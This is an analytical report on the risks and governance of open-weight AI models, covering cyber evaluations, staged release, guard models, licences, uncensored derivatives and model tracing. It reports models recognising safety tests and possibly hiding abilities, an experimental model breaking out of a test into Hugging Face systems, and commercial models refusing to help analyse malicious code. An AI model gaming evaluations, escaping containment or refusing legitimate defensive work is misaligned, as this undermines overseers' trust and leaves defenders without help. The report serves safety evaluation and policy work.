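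The agencies also used The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network with about 20 machines. AISI estimates the attack would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 reached step 11, and the most capable American models averaged 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, and the best closed models did so in six or seven.

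UK AISI and CAISI concluded that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself if someone directs it to and gives it initial access. The simulated network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so a well-run company would be a harder target. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks.

One success in ten attempts also gives only a very rough estimate of the true success rate, which could plausibly be from under 1% to over 40%. If the rate is 10% and attempts are independent, someone who tries ten times has about a 65% chance of succeeding at least once. Failed attempts have no consequences in a simulation, but on a real network they could alert the owner.

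Neither assessment included a fine-tuned model. For cyber tasks, removing refusals would probably have changed little, because GLM-5.2 never refused the ExploitBench tasks and Kimi K3's safeguards did not interfere. It is still unknown how much the models would have improved with further training in hacking. OpenAI achieved little when it tried such training on gpt-oss, but that was a much weaker model, and its failures came more from limits in general ability than in hacking skill.

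In biology, where GLM-5.2 refuses more, removing refusals might matter more. CAISI did not test this.

The US government may continue to test few open-weight models before release. Its voluntary review programme for new AI models apparently excludes them, according to an opinion piece in Tech Policy Press.

### What testers can fail to draw out

Getting a model to show its full ability is called elicitation. The tester has to find good instructions, give the model suitable tools and allow it enough time. A poor result may mean that the model lacks the ability or that the tester did not elicit it.

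AISI says its tests of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro probably underestimate both models slightly, because it made no special effort to get their best performance. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 until step 11 of the simulated network attack and then stalled. AISI could not tell whether the model lacked the hacking skill for the next step or lost track of a long task. If it lost track, better supporting software might get it further without any change to its weights.

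The time limit is also partly a matter of cost. AISI stopped each run at 100 million tokens, which it estimated would cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. An attacker with a few thousand dollars could run either model for far longer, or many times over. A longer run would not help a model that is permanently stuck, but a test with a tight limit cannot rule out that more time would help.

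Tests without tools can miss even more. Web browsing and the removal of refusals together accounted for much of gpt-oss's improvement in biology. If a model was trained on filtered data, a test without a search tool measures what the filter removed but not what a user could do with the model and an internet connection. The gpt-oss comparison had this problem too, because most of the rival open models had no browsing tool. OpenAI tried to allow for this by including Perplexity Deep Research, a search product apparently built on DeepSeek R1.

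More complex tools could raise scores further. OpenAI gave gpt-oss a browser and a terminal, but it cites research in which results improved when software divided a task among several copies of a model. Developers can reduce the risk of underestimating a model by testing it with the best tools available, but they cannot test with tools that don't exist yet.

### Models that recognise tests

A model may also behave differently because it recognises that it is being tested. The Next Web's *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* reports results for several models that Neo Research, a safety laboratory in Singapore, published in June 2026. Neo adapted an Anthropic test that puts a model in a fictional situation where someone threatens its goals or continued operation, and measured how often the model recognised the test and adjusted its response.

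Claude 4.5 Opus scored highest, at nearly 80%. Among the open models, Kimi K2.6 scored 60%, GLM-5.1 scored 39% and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 17%. DeepSeek's low score offers limited reassurance, because it recognised the fictional scenario as a test in its written reasoning, and Neo's researchers thought it lacked the reasoning skill to act on this consistently.

The exact percentages are uncertain. *EvalDetectBench* (2026), a benchmark for this kind of awareness, notes that there is no well-defined correct answer to measure against. It asked models questions designed to reveal whether they recognised a test. A fixed set of questions worked well for some models and badly for others, so the benchmark used questions chosen separately for each model. Differences between models in Neo's results may therefore partly reflect how well one method suited each model.

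The problem is likely to grow as models get larger. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) examined 15 open-weight models and found that their ability to tell tests from real use increased predictably with size. The paper warns that models that can tell the difference might hide dangerous abilities during testing.

Neo tested how models behave, not how much they know about weapons. The results apply most directly to tests of refusals, because a model that refuses more often when it suspects a test will look safer than it is. In tests of dangerous ability, a model could deliberately do badly. Worst-case testing should be less vulnerable to both problems because it removes refusals and uses training that rewards high scores, which encourages the model to use whatever ability it has. This is a partial solution, because OpenAI and Thinking Machines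 could train their models on only some of the relevant tasks.

Publishing a model's weights lets outsiders examine its internal activations for signs that it has detected a test, which they cannot do through an ordinary API.

### How quickly the results go out of date

A comparison with other models starts to go out of date as soon as one of them has a successor. GLM-5.2 was probably the strongest open model when Z.ai released it on June 16, 2026, but Kimi K3 outperformed it on cyber tests a month later. Moonshot released the still stronger Kimi K3.1 Pro on November 4. By then, a developer relying on a comparison from June would have been using a baseline much weaker than the models people could download.

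Because of this, an old comparison overstates how much a new release adds. An old assurance can also be too comforting, because a model that was "no worse than others" in July might have been acceptable only given the dangers and defences at that time. Whether releases should be judged by comparison with existing models at all is a separate dispute.

The worst case for a single model can also rise after testing, as attackers' methods improve and computing gets cheaper. In the formula, A(B) grows while θ does not change.

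### How much testing a model needs

Testing every open model as thoroughly as OpenAI tested gpt-oss would be impractical. Casper and colleagues note that fine-tuning and other tampering methods make evaluation expensive, particularly across the thousands of existing models. A small university team publishing a weak model should not have to simulate an attacker with a million-dollar budget.

In *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) argue that evaluations should match the particular risks of open weights. They say existing practices mostly assume a closed model and miss those risks. They proposed four evaluation approaches and reviewed 37 open model families released from 2025 to April 2026. Only one family satisfied all four, and most satisfied none. The review predates the releases of GLM-5.2, Inkling and Kimi K3.

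Tse and colleagues scale the amount of testing to how close a model comes to the best closed models. By that measure, Thinking Machines' study was reasonably thorough for a model of Inkling's ability, and its main weakness was that the company published so little about it. Kimi K3 was much closer than Inkling to the frontier in cybersecurity, so a test of only the unmodified model in a single field was thin by the same measure.

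Whether a test is proportionate also depends on how much it can reveal. *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (2026), which draws on workshops held by the European Commission's AI Office, says a suitable evaluation must account for how people will access the model. For an open-weight model, that includes the ability to modify it. Many refusal tests may therefore reveal less than one short test of a version modified not to refuse.

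A test must also be sensitive enough to detect meaningful changes in performance. On OpenAI's simulated networks, every model scored zero without hints, so the results could not distinguish a modified gpt-oss from the original. A test so easy that every model passes has the same problem.

A developer with little money could begin by removing the refusals from a copy of its model and repeating the most relevant tests with a search tool. If the modified copy comes close to the strongest open model in a dangerous field, the developer has good reason to pay for the harder test, in which specialists train the model to be as capable as possible in that field.

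## What can a developer still decide at the moment of release?

When a model is ready to publish, its developer has already made most of the decisions that determine how safe the weights will be. The developer can still decide who gets access first, whether to publish a guard model, which licence to use, and what to put in the documentation. Only the decision about early access can hold back someone who wants to misuse the model, and only until the weights are public. The other three mainly help people who already want to use the model responsibly.

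### The order of access

A developer can publish the weights immediately or widen access in steps (staged release), and can choose among several levels of access.

| Form of access | Who can use the model | What the developer can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Hosted, vetted users | Organisations the developer has checked | Filter, monitor, ban users, replace or withdraw the model |
| Hosted, public | Anyone with an account | The same, with many more users to watch |
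| Vetted download | Organisations the developer has checked, on their own machines | Enforce a contract, refuse further copies |
| Gated download | Anyone who accepts the terms | Keep a record of who accepted |
| Public weights | Anyone | Publish new versions and advice |

The developer loses the most control between the second and third rows, when the file leaves its servers. Vetted download only works if every recipient keeps the file secure. Meta gave the weights of its first LLaMA model only to approved researchers in February 2023, and someone posted them online about a week later.

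A gated download restricts access much less than its name suggests. To download the Swiss model described in *Apertus 1.5* (2026), users go through a Hugging Face page that records their agreement to an acceptable-use policy, but they don't have to prove who they are or why they want the model. The weights also have an Apache 2.0 licence, which allows redistribution, so anyone who has downloaded them can post an ungated copy.

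Some developers stop at the first row. Anthropic initially offered Claude Mythos Preview only to trusted defenders, who found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software, according to Fasano and colleagues. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* says that the OpenAI and Anthropic models best at exploiting security flaws permanently require registration, whereas Z.ai chose temporary restrictions for GLM-5.3.

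### GLM-5.3's two-week delay

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on August 14, 2026, and said it would hold back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen the model's safeguards. The company's model card, *GLM-5.3*, states that cyber capability "developed faster than we expected" during post-training. But Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* reports that Z.ai had specifically trained the model to find vulnerabilities by letting it practise in controlled environments.

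Subscribers to Z.ai's coding service got hosted access to the model the same day, without the two-week wait, according to 杨 (2026) in *智谱发布 GLM-5.3*, a report for the Chinese news site DoNews. Z.ai reserved the most sensitive exploit features for vetted security partners, according to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* (2026). The weights became public on August 28, according to KIberblick's *GLM-5.3* (2026). *GLM-5.3*, by the Italian firm noze, dates their release to August 25, perhaps because the files appeared before the official announcement.

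Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI told Reuters that, to his knowledge, no Chinese lab had publicly justified delaying weights on safety grounds before.

#### What defenders could do with the time

During the delay, the partners could use GLM-5.3 to look for flaws in their own systems before attackers could download the model. Z.ai also offered to scan the code of open-source projects for maintainers who asked.

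On the day of the announcement, Z.ai published a ledger of 2,436 vulnerabilities that its models had found in 269 software projects. The ledger is evidence that the models can help defenders, but not that the two-week delay helped them, because Z.ai had found these flaws before the delay began. Two weeks is also often too short for someone to write a fix and for users to install it.

The choice of partners matters too. *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3* (2026) names two Chinese universities and six Chinese security firms that helped test the model. They found flaws in software used worldwide, including Android, Windows and macOS, so their work could protect people outside China. But a hospital or bank outside the programme had no early access to the exploit features to test its own network.

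Z.ai's two-week delay was short compared with the time defenders already had. AISI estimates that open models trail closed ones in cyber capability by four to seven months, so the delay added roughly a tenth to that time at most. Two weeks could be enough to fix a few urgent flaws, but not to prepare a whole country's networks.

#### What changed in the model

Z.ai has disclosed very little about the safeguards on GLM-5.3. According to the DoNews report, the aim is to limit the model's potential for attack as far as possible while keeping its value for defence. *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic's Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) lists three kinds of protection: screening risky requests, monitoring the model's work, and training it to reject malicious tasks. Of these, only the training is certain to be part of the downloaded model.

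The model card has no safety section and no description of what Z.ai did during the two weeks. Its main cyber scores match those in the August 14 announcement, including 84.5% on CyberGym and 54.4% on ExploitBench. Either the hardening left these abilities intact or Z.ai did not repeat the tests on the final version. If the hardening was meant to improve refusals, the result was weak, since Anthropic's researchers got past them in at least 64% of simulated tests a month later.

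KIberblick concludes that outsiders cannot judge what Z.ai's delay achieved. It is also unclear whether the delay could have changed the decision to release the weights. Z.ai announced the length of the delay in advance and kept to it, which is more consistent with giving defenders a head start than with running a test the model could fail. A staged release is most useful when the developer says beforehand what finding would make it keep the weights private.

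### Guard models

A company that uses a guard model usually runs it twice, first on the user's request and then on the main model's reply. If the guard flags either one as breaking its rules, the company's software blocks it, sends it to a human or substitutes a refusal.

Meta's Llama Guard is a Llama model fine-tuned to label conversations "safe" or "unsafe" against a list of hazard categories and to name the category violated. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, released in October 2025, instead takes a policy that the deployer writes and reasons about it before giving a verdict. A bank and a gaming forum can therefore use the same guard with different rules, and change those rules without retraining the model. The reasoning makes each check slower and more expensive.

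Meta's 2024 model card for Llama Guard 3 reports a false-positive rate of 4.0% on the company's own English test of replies, down from 8.1% for the previous version. A false positive is a harmless text that the guard labels unsafe. Suppose a service produces a million replies a day and 1,000 of them are harmful:

- The guard wrongly flags 4% of the 999,000 harmless replies, or about 40,000.
- Even if it catches all 1,000 harmful ones, about 40 of every 41 flagged replies are harmless.

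The service can raise the threshold for flagging a reply, but it will then miss more harmful replies. The real error rate may also be higher than the published one, because users write in many languages and some disguise their requests.

A guard also has trouble with the requests that refusal training handles poorly. GLM-5.2 attempted every exploit-building task in CAISI's test that did not state a malicious purpose, and a guard would have had little more information with which to judge those requests. A strict policy could block all exploit work, but that would make the model useless to security teams.

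A published guard model saves a great deal of work for a deployer who wants one. It runs on the deployer's machines, so the app's users can't turn it off.

Someone who runs the weights privately can leave the guard out. A developer could require the guard in the licence but could not see whether a private user complied.

Publishing the guard also creates a risk for deployers who use it. An attacker can download the guard, test different wordings in private until one gets through, and then use that wording on a deployer's service. Deployers can reduce this risk by adding their own rules and banning accounts that keep probing their service.

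### Restrictions in the licence

A licence sets the legal conditions for using, changing and redistributing a model. Standard open-source licences such as MIT and Apache 2.0 allow almost anything. Some developers write their own licences instead. *Unlocking the Weights* (2026), a guide for businesses by the law firm Cooley, lists limits on commercial use, bans on certain uses, branding requirements and bans on using a model to train a competitor. Only some of these terms relate to safety.

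GLM-5.3's licence is close to the MIT licence, with one added condition. A company that sells access to the model as a service and has revenue above $10 billion in any 12 months must pass a Z.ai security review before any commercial use. Z.ai decides what the review covers. noze points out that the condition does not apply to companies that build the model into a product for end users or pass requests on to another host.

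This clause applies to a few very large cloud companies, which would probably comply because they have lawyers and reputations to protect. It doesn't affect smaller hosts or anyone running the model privately. It also doesn't cover GLM-5.3-Flash, a smaller version that Z.ai published under the plain MIT licence. By September 2, people had downloaded Flash almost five times as often as the full model.

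Developers disagree about whether a licence should restrict how people use a model. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) notes that the Llama 3.1 licence includes an acceptable-use policy that also applies to people who redistribute modified versions. Google's Gemma 2 had a similar policy, but *One Offset, Many Models* (2026) lists a Gemma 4 model under Apache 2.0. The *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026), on a family of Japanese models, says its developers chose Apache 2.0 because people who intend to misuse a model may ignore the licence, while custom terms create legal work for everyone else.

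That argument is right about determined attackers, but a licence can still influence companies, which can be sued. Whether a court would enforce the terms is another matter. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, identify several weaknesses:

- Model weights may not qualify for copyright, because copyright requires a human author, and open-source licences are copyright licences.
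- A use policy normally binds people only if they agreed to it or had proper notice. American courts have been sceptical of terms that a website merely links to.
- Apache 2.0 grants broad, unconditional rights, so a separate policy that takes some of them away conflicts with the licence.
- The developer usually cannot see what people do with a downloaded model.

The second and third problems combine in Alibaba's Qwen models. Most have an Apache 2.0 licence, and Alibaba also has a usage policy, but the model cards do not mention it, so a user could download Qwen without learning that the policy exists. A gated download like the one for Apertus 1.5 deals with the notice problem, but only for people who get the model through the gate.

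### Whether restrictions reach derivatives

A licence can require everyone who modifies a model to pass on its restrictions. The weights file doesn't contain those restrictions, so people pass them on only if they state them when they upload the modified model.

Xu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *A governance horizon for ethical-use constraints in open-weight AI models*, checked this across 2,142,823 model repositories on Hugging Face, using data from October 2025. They found 1,916 original models with ethical-use restrictions and traced 133,812 descendants up to ten steps away. A compressed version of a fine-tuned Llama model, for example, is two steps from the original. A program searched the licence text for prohibitions, and its results matched the researchers' reference labels on 95% of 200 sample licences.

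The share of descendants that still showed a restriction halved every 1.31 steps. At that rate, only about a fifth would still show it after three steps.

Xu and colleagues also found that public information was enough to determine the status of 38% of models one step from the original. The share rose above half at some points between the second and fourth steps, then fell to 26% at the sixth and 9% at the seventh. They call the seventh step the "governance horizon" because at least 80% of models there could not be audited. The 9% includes models whose permissive licence visibly contradicts the restrictions they inherited, so it is not a compliance rate.

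Ordinary software did better in a comparison using Python packages, where licences also became less restrictive over the first two steps but the trend then levelled off. A Python package lists its dependencies in a machine-readable form, whereas a modified model contains the altered weights themselves, and its uploader has to add any reference to the original by hand. In a simulation, requiring licence declarations for three quarters of the models with missing information moved the horizon from seven steps to about 20 on average, although the result varied widely between runs.

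These figures measure only public evidence of restrictions. A restriction may still legally apply to a derivative whose page doesn't mention it, and one that the page does mention may be unenforceable. The study also didn't look at what people used the models for. The missing information probably most harms companies that want to comply, because they can't find out which terms apply to them.

Restrictions are lost even more often when developers build models into applications. *Don't Trust the Label* (2026) found that licences written specifically for machine learning, some of which forbid uses such as surveillance, carried over from model to application only 4.2% of the time. It advises anyone who needs users to comply with restrictions to use contracts or gated access in addition to a licence.

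### What the documentation should contain

A model card is the documentation published with a model. Its safety information matters most to the people who will build on the model, because they have to decide what to test and which safeguards to add.

Chae and colleagues examined the 500 most-downloaded open-weight models on Hugging Face in January 2026. They found model cards for 99.6% of them, safety-specific content for 75.2% and a use policy for only 21.2%. The 75.2% is probably too high, because their analysis relied on keywords. The list for chemical, biological and nuclear risks included words beginning with "capabilit", so a card that only mentioned the model's capabilities could count as having safety content. A model's popularity made no difference to how much its card covered.

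GLM-5.3's model card, for example, describes how Z.ai measured the model's hacking ability in enough detail for others to repeat many of the tests, including the time limits and the websites the model could reach. The card has nothing comparable on how often the model refuses harmful requests, which would matter to a company deciding whether to offer it to the public.

Chae and colleagues propose a template for a separate "safety card". Combined with the evidence from earlier tests, it suggests that a builder needs to know:

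- *Which version and settings the developer tested.* Nemotron 3.5 Lightning's risk score more than doubled when its "thinking" mode was off, so a result for one mode says little about the other.
- *What else was running during the tests.* If the developer used a guard model or a filter, a deployer without one should expect worse results.
- *Where the model's behaviour came from.* Developers often train on text or feedback from another company's model, and may copy its blind spots along with its refusals.
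- *How refusals held up* against rephrased requests, role-play and long conversations, with the number of prompts and the method of grading.
- *How much effort it took to remove the safeguards*, and what fine-tuning did to them.
- *What the developer did not test*, such as other languages or use as an agent.

The fifth item needs some care because the template also has a field for the most effective way of bypassing the safeguards, and publishing that method would help attackers as much as builders. A company can judge the risk from just the amount of data and computation the bypass took, and the developer can share the method privately with people who need it to fix the problem.

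Developers write their own cards and have reasons to leave out bad results. Chae and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest outside audits as a check. They also state in their template that the safety results apply only to that specific release, and they ask people who publish derivatives to run new tests. But an uploader can still copy the original card, including its refusal scores, onto a version that no longer refuses anything.

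## What happens to models after release, and who can still act?

People have published thousands of open-weight models with the refusals removed, and tens of thousands of image models made to depict particular real people. Researchers can count the files and their downloads but seldom see how people use them. The original developer can do little after release. Most of the remaining options belong to hosting sites, companies that offer open models to the public, and investigators.

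### How many modified models there are

In July 2026, Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 models whose tags indicated that their safeguards had been removed, according to *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), an article on the news site Transformer. The count leaves out any that uploaders didn't tag this way.

A wider search, 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), covers January 2024 to early March 2026. The company searched Hugging Face for 55 terms, including Chinese and Japanese ones, and went through everything that 15 prolific uploaders had published. GPT-5 then sorted the 17,727 results and rejected 30% of them as irrelevant. That left 12,360 repositories (a repository is a page with its files):

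- 3,471 original models whose safeguards someone had deliberately removed
- 8,164 compressed copies of such models
- 547 merges, which combine such a model with others
- 178 datasets for removing safeguards or training harmful behaviour

Two thirds of the total are therefore compressed copies, which store each weight less precisely so that the model fits on an ordinary computer. Nobody checked GPT-5's sorting by hand, so its error rate is unknown.

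Lin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, used a different method to find 11,598 models. They mapped which Hugging Face models and datasets came from which others, then trained a program to spread labels along those links from about 1,200 known cases. For example, a model fine-tuned on a dataset with all the refusals deleted probably doesn't refuse much, even if its page doesn't mention this. The researchers tested a random sample of 84 models and confirmed all of them. However, their definition includes models that never had safeguards.

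These counts differ too much in method to form a trend, but individual sources show growth. Michigan Public's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026), an NPR report, states that Hugging Face listed about 600 models modified with one popular removal technique in 2024 and more than 6,000 by May 2026. 10a Labs links much of the recent growth to a tool that automated the work in November 2025. People published about 89 new originals a month before then and about 338 a month over the next four and a half months, while the number of accounts producing them rose from roughly 640 to more than 1,055.

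The modified models mostly work as labeled. In *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (Sokhansanj, 2025), 20 of them complied with 80% of unsafe requests on average, compared with 19% for unmodified models. The test counted nonsense and software errors as refusals, so the remaining 20% were not all actual refusals.

### What download figures show

Sokhansanj also counted downloads for 8,608 repositories of modified models that he had found by keyword. The downloads totaled 43.1 million by September 2025, while a single ordinary model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, had 38.4 million. The modified models were a small part of Hugging Face, which then hosted more than two million models.

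A model's download count can differ from its number of users. Someone who runs a model on a new rented server each day may download it each time, and Hugging Face publishes no per-user figures. But its count excludes copies that people share privately or get from other sites, and about a tenth of the repositories had no download figures.

A study's definition of "uncensored" matters even more. Lin and colleagues report that 25 of the models in their study had more than a million downloads each, and that one had over 19 million. But the most downloaded was an ordinary pretrained model with no safeguards to remove. Many developers would have wanted it as a starting point for their own work, so its downloads are almost no evidence of demand for harmful answers.

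Software built on the models gives slightly better evidence of actual use. 10a Labs found 1,643 projects on the code-sharing site GitHub that use or recommend a model without safeguards. It classified 411 of them (25%) as malicious by design, for purposes such as fraud or writing malware. The rest could serve either good or bad purposes. General chatbots were the largest group, at 37%, and cybersecurity tools made up 16%.

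The number of new projects began to climb in mid-2025, months before the automated removal tool appeared. The rise coincided with improvements to a registry that lets people install a model with one command, so easy installation may matter more to developers than the number of modified models available. Most projects attracted little attention, with an average of about seven GitHub stars (bookmarks) each. The existence of a project designed for fraud is not evidence that anyone has lost money to it.

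### Sexual images of real people

The best-documented harm from open models involves images. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) identified almost 35,000 downloadable variants of image models that depict particular people. Users had downloaded them about 15 million times since November 2022. The people depicted ranged from global celebrities to Instagram users with fewer than 10,000 followers. Of 2,000 variants examined more closely, 96% depicted women, and none gave any sign that the woman had agreed.

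Many of the descriptions indicated that the variant was for making sexual images, which the hosting sites' own terms prohibit. The researchers examined only names, tags and descriptions and generated no images, so they measured the supply of these tools. Each variant can make an unlimited number of images, so the number of images could be far higher than the number of downloads.

Most of the variants are adapters (small add-on files). These make abuse easy because someone can train one on a good home computer in about 15 minutes.

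The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) is a British organisation that works to remove child sexual abuse imagery from the internet. In 2025, its analysts assessed 8,029 AI-generated images and videos as realistic depictions of such abuse, according to the IWF's *Harm without limits* (2026). They found 3,443 AI-generated videos that year, up from 13 in 2024. Pandey reports in *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* that the IWF found 6,310 still images in the first half of 2026, compared with 4,512 in all of 2025.

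These totals include material from any kind of generator, so they do not measure the harm from open models alone. Part of the rise could come from better detection. The clearest link to modified models comes from a dark web forum where IWF analysts found 202 custom models in December 2025, some of which produced likenesses of identified abuse victims. The model files are small and work offline, so people can keep using and sharing them after a website removes them.

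### Filtering the data for image models

Developers of image models have tried several kinds of data filtering. LAION removed known abuse images from LAION-5B, its public collection of billions of captioned images, by matching them against a database. Stability AI trained its Stable Diffusion 2 models without the images a classifier rated most sexual, but researchers later showed the models could still produce explicit pictures.

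Image models can combine things they have learned separately, so a model trained on images of children and on adult sexual content may be able to produce abuse imagery even if its training data contained none. Removing only illegal images from the training data is therefore not enough. Child-safety organisations recommend removing all images of children from training data that includes adult sexual content.

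Creţu, Kireev and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation*, tested whether removing children from the data works. For legal and ethical reasons, they used a harmless stand-in, a picture of a child wearing glasses. They treat a model as secure against a given attacker if:

t₁ + t₂ × Q ≥ t_max

- t₁ is the time the attacker spends modifying the model, which is zero if they use it as released.
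- t₂ is the time it takes to generate and check one image.
- Q is the number of attempts needed to succeed with a chosen probability, such as 95%. If each attempt has a 20% chance of success, Q is 14.
- t_max is how long the developer wants the safeguard to hold, for instance 20 years.

The developer of a closed model can aim for a very large Q. For an open model, t₁ also has to be large, ideally close to the time needed to train a new model from scratch.

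Filtering achieved neither. The best of more than 20 detection methods found 94% of the children, which would leave millions of pictures of children in a dataset of billions. Models trained on the filtered data were still highly likely to produce the test image within 12 attempts, although the children in their images looked at least six years older than those from unfiltered models. Less than an hour of fine-tuning then removed nearly all of the remaining protection, and it worked even on a model trained on perfectly filtered data. Creţu and colleagues conclude that current filters give open-weight models no protection against this misuse.

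Filtering also affected ordinary users, because it made the models worse at drawing playgrounds and at showing young women when someone asked for a "woman" or "mother".

Filtering worked better in Deep Ignorance, probably because specialised virology is harder for a model to pick up than a child's appearance, which it can learn from ordinary photographs.

### Cyber misuse and cyber defence

Stokel-Walker writes that the dangers of modified models "aren't hypothetical" and cites Anthropic's September 2026 tests of GLM-5.3. The model built working exploits for known browser flaws in 12% of attempts. In separate tests, it complied with every harmful request after the researchers removed its safeguards. These results measure what the model can do and aren't evidence that criminals have used it.

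Direct evidence of use is limited. On three underground forums, Lin and colleagues found 32 listings that involved models without safeguards, mostly for erotic role-play, malicious code and hacking. Experienced members taught newcomers to build cheap alternatives to commercial criminal chatbots. The researchers also traced 52 web applications to such models. Some of these applications offered hacking help or malicious code, and some had paying customers.

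Michigan Public describes a member of a cybercrime forum who wanted help with scam calls and was recommended a removal tool. In another case, someone in a chat room for Islamic State supporters claimed to have researched explosives with an "uncensored" AI. Michigan Public calls this evidence anecdotal. Such claims may also be boasts, and neither case shows how much the model helped.

The clearest example of defenders using an open-weight model comes from Hugging Face. In summer 2026, an experimental OpenAI model broke out of a cybersecurity test and got into Hugging Face's systems. SiliconANGLE's *Hugging Face uses open-weights Z.ai GLM 5.2 to battle attacker* (2026) reports that the model reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. Hugging Face first asked commercial American models to help analyse the attack, but they refused to examine some of the malicious code,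 as Hall explains in *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety*. The company then used GLM-5.2 to analyse its logs.

GLM-5.2's compliance with requests involving malicious code counted against it in CAISI's tests, but here it helped the victim of an attack. This is only one incident, and companies could also solve the problem by giving verified defenders access to closed models with fewer restrictions. Hanna Foerster, a Cambridge researcher quoted by Hall, says that some providers do this for defensive work but that academics who study attacks find such access much harder to get.

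### What hosting platforms can do

Hugging Face's content policy bans models designed to disrupt systems, gain unauthorised access or generate malicious code. A model without refusals doesn't necessarily break that rule, because it may not be designed for any particular purpose. Police can use one to simulate a terrorist attack, for example, and security researchers can use one to study malware.

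Hugging Face's enforcement looks inconsistent. In early October 2026, it took down a modified version of GLM-5.3 whose name advertised it for offensive hacking. Stokel-Walker found that the same uploader still had several models on the site a month later, and that other people were offering models explicitly for cyberattacks. Hugging Face did not answer questions about why it had removed only that model. Lin and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the site does not screen for such models in advance and acts only when users report them.

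Removal also works less well once other people have copied or modified a model, because taking down the original leaves their versions in place. Originals in the 10a Labs census had an average of 2.4 compressed copies each, mostly from other accounts. Lin and colleagues found that a third of the modified models on Hugging Face had also spread to five other platforms.

10a Labs suggests that the people who make compressed copies are the weakest point in the supply of modified models. Three accounts produced 52% of the compressed versions, while the originals came from more than a thousand accounts. One of the three has since disappeared from Hugging Face, along with its models. 10a Labs did not measure whether the account's disappearance made modified models harder to get, and much of the copying is automated, so someone else could probably take over.

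Takedowns can still hinder casual misusers. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, told Stokel-Walker that it was not helpful for Hugging Face to make such models available to everyone. The developer of the automated tool objects that takedowns would let a few large companies decide what is acceptable, and that powerful people would keep unrestricted models while everyone else lost them. He told NPR that he is working to keep the tool available if hosting sites begin removing the models it produces.

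Removal is much easier to justify for models made to produce child abuse imagery, because they have no legitimate use to weigh against the harm. British law now bans adapting or sharing models for this purpose, according to InternetUA's *Кількість створених ШІ зображень із насильством над дітьми* (2026), which relays a report in *The Guardian*. When the IWF published its report in March 2026, the United States had no federal law that explicitly covered such generators, and the EU was still negotiating one. A site can therefore commit a crime in one country by hosting a file that another country doesn't specifically ban.

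### What deployers can do

Companies that run open models for other people can still filter requests and ban customers. In August 2026, seven of the ten most-used models on OpenRouter, a marketplace for access to AI models, were open-weight models from China, according to a Mozilla report that Hall cites.

Companies that run models also choose which versions to offer. When Sokhansanj checked OpenRouter in October 2025, only one of its 529 models had been modified to remove safeguards. Leaving out such models kept them away from people who couldn't run one themselves, but this works only if companies are willing to do it. 10a Labs describes one company that commissioned a model without safeguards and sells access to it. Other people then published 73 copies of that model on Hugging Face.

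For agents, the deployer's choices may matter more than the model's refusals. Avijit Ghosh of Hugging Face told Hall that safety increasingly depends on the whole system around a model, including an agent's permissions and whether it runs in an isolated environment. For example, an agent without access to a company's customer database can't leak it, even if someone has modified the model's weights.

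### Fingerprints and watermarks

Investigators who find a harmful service or a suspicious file may want to know which model is behind it. Several techniques can help, and they differ in what the investigator needs.

Software adds a text watermark as the model writes. At each step, it uses a secret key to choose, say, half of the possible tokens and makes them slightly more probable. Readers don't notice, but someone with the key can count how many tokens belong to the favoured half. In an unwatermarked text of 200 tokens, about 100 would. Finding 140 would be strong evidence of a watermark, because chance alone would produce that many less than once in a million texts. The watermark is not built into the weights, so, as Casper and colleagues point out, anyone who runs an open model can turn it off.

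Developers can instead mark the weights by training the model to give a peculiar answer to a secret prompt, which works as a fingerprint. An investigator who suspects that a chatbot runs on a stolen or modified model can send it the prompt without seeing the weights. Developers can also add a faint pattern of numbers across the weights, but checking for it later normally requires access to the weights.

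A third approach, which needs no mark, compares the weights of two models to test statistically whether the models were trained independently. Light fine-tuning changes most weights only slightly, so a derivative usually still resembles its parent. Researchers have used such comparisons to reconstruct family trees of models. This could help when an uploader doesn't name the original model on the derivative's page, an omission that is one reason licence restrictions disappear from derivatives.

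All these methods work less well after people alter open models in the usual ways. Casper and colleagues report that watermarks can become undetectable after compression, fine-tuning, merging or pruning (deleting some of the weights). Most of the repositories that 10a Labs counted were compressed copies, so a mark that cannot survive compression would be missing from much of what investigators want to trace. Some marks withstand direct attempts to remove them but fail if someone trains a new model on the old one's answers. Nobody has a standard test of how well marks survive several changes in a row.

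Comparing weights is difficult for merged models, which have more than one parent, and for models of different designs. It also takes a lot of computation at scale, because checking one new upload against every model on Hugging Face would require more than two million comparisons, and people may upload thousands of models a day.

Developers seem to make little use of these methods. Casper and colleagues reviewed the technical reports for ten of the most popular open-weight model families of 2025, and for several image and video models that people often use for deepfakes. They found no mention of watermarks, fingerprints or any other way of tracing a model. Some developers may use them without disclosing it, since a mark is harder to remove if nobody knows about it.

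Even a perfect fingerprint identifies the model, not the person using it. It can help a developer enforce a licence or help investigators learn which models criminals prefer, but it cannot stop a copy from running.

### Use that nobody observes

The largest gap in the evidence concerns private use. Researchers mostly see people who publish their models, share their code or talk about their plans, and a careful criminal has reason to avoid all three.

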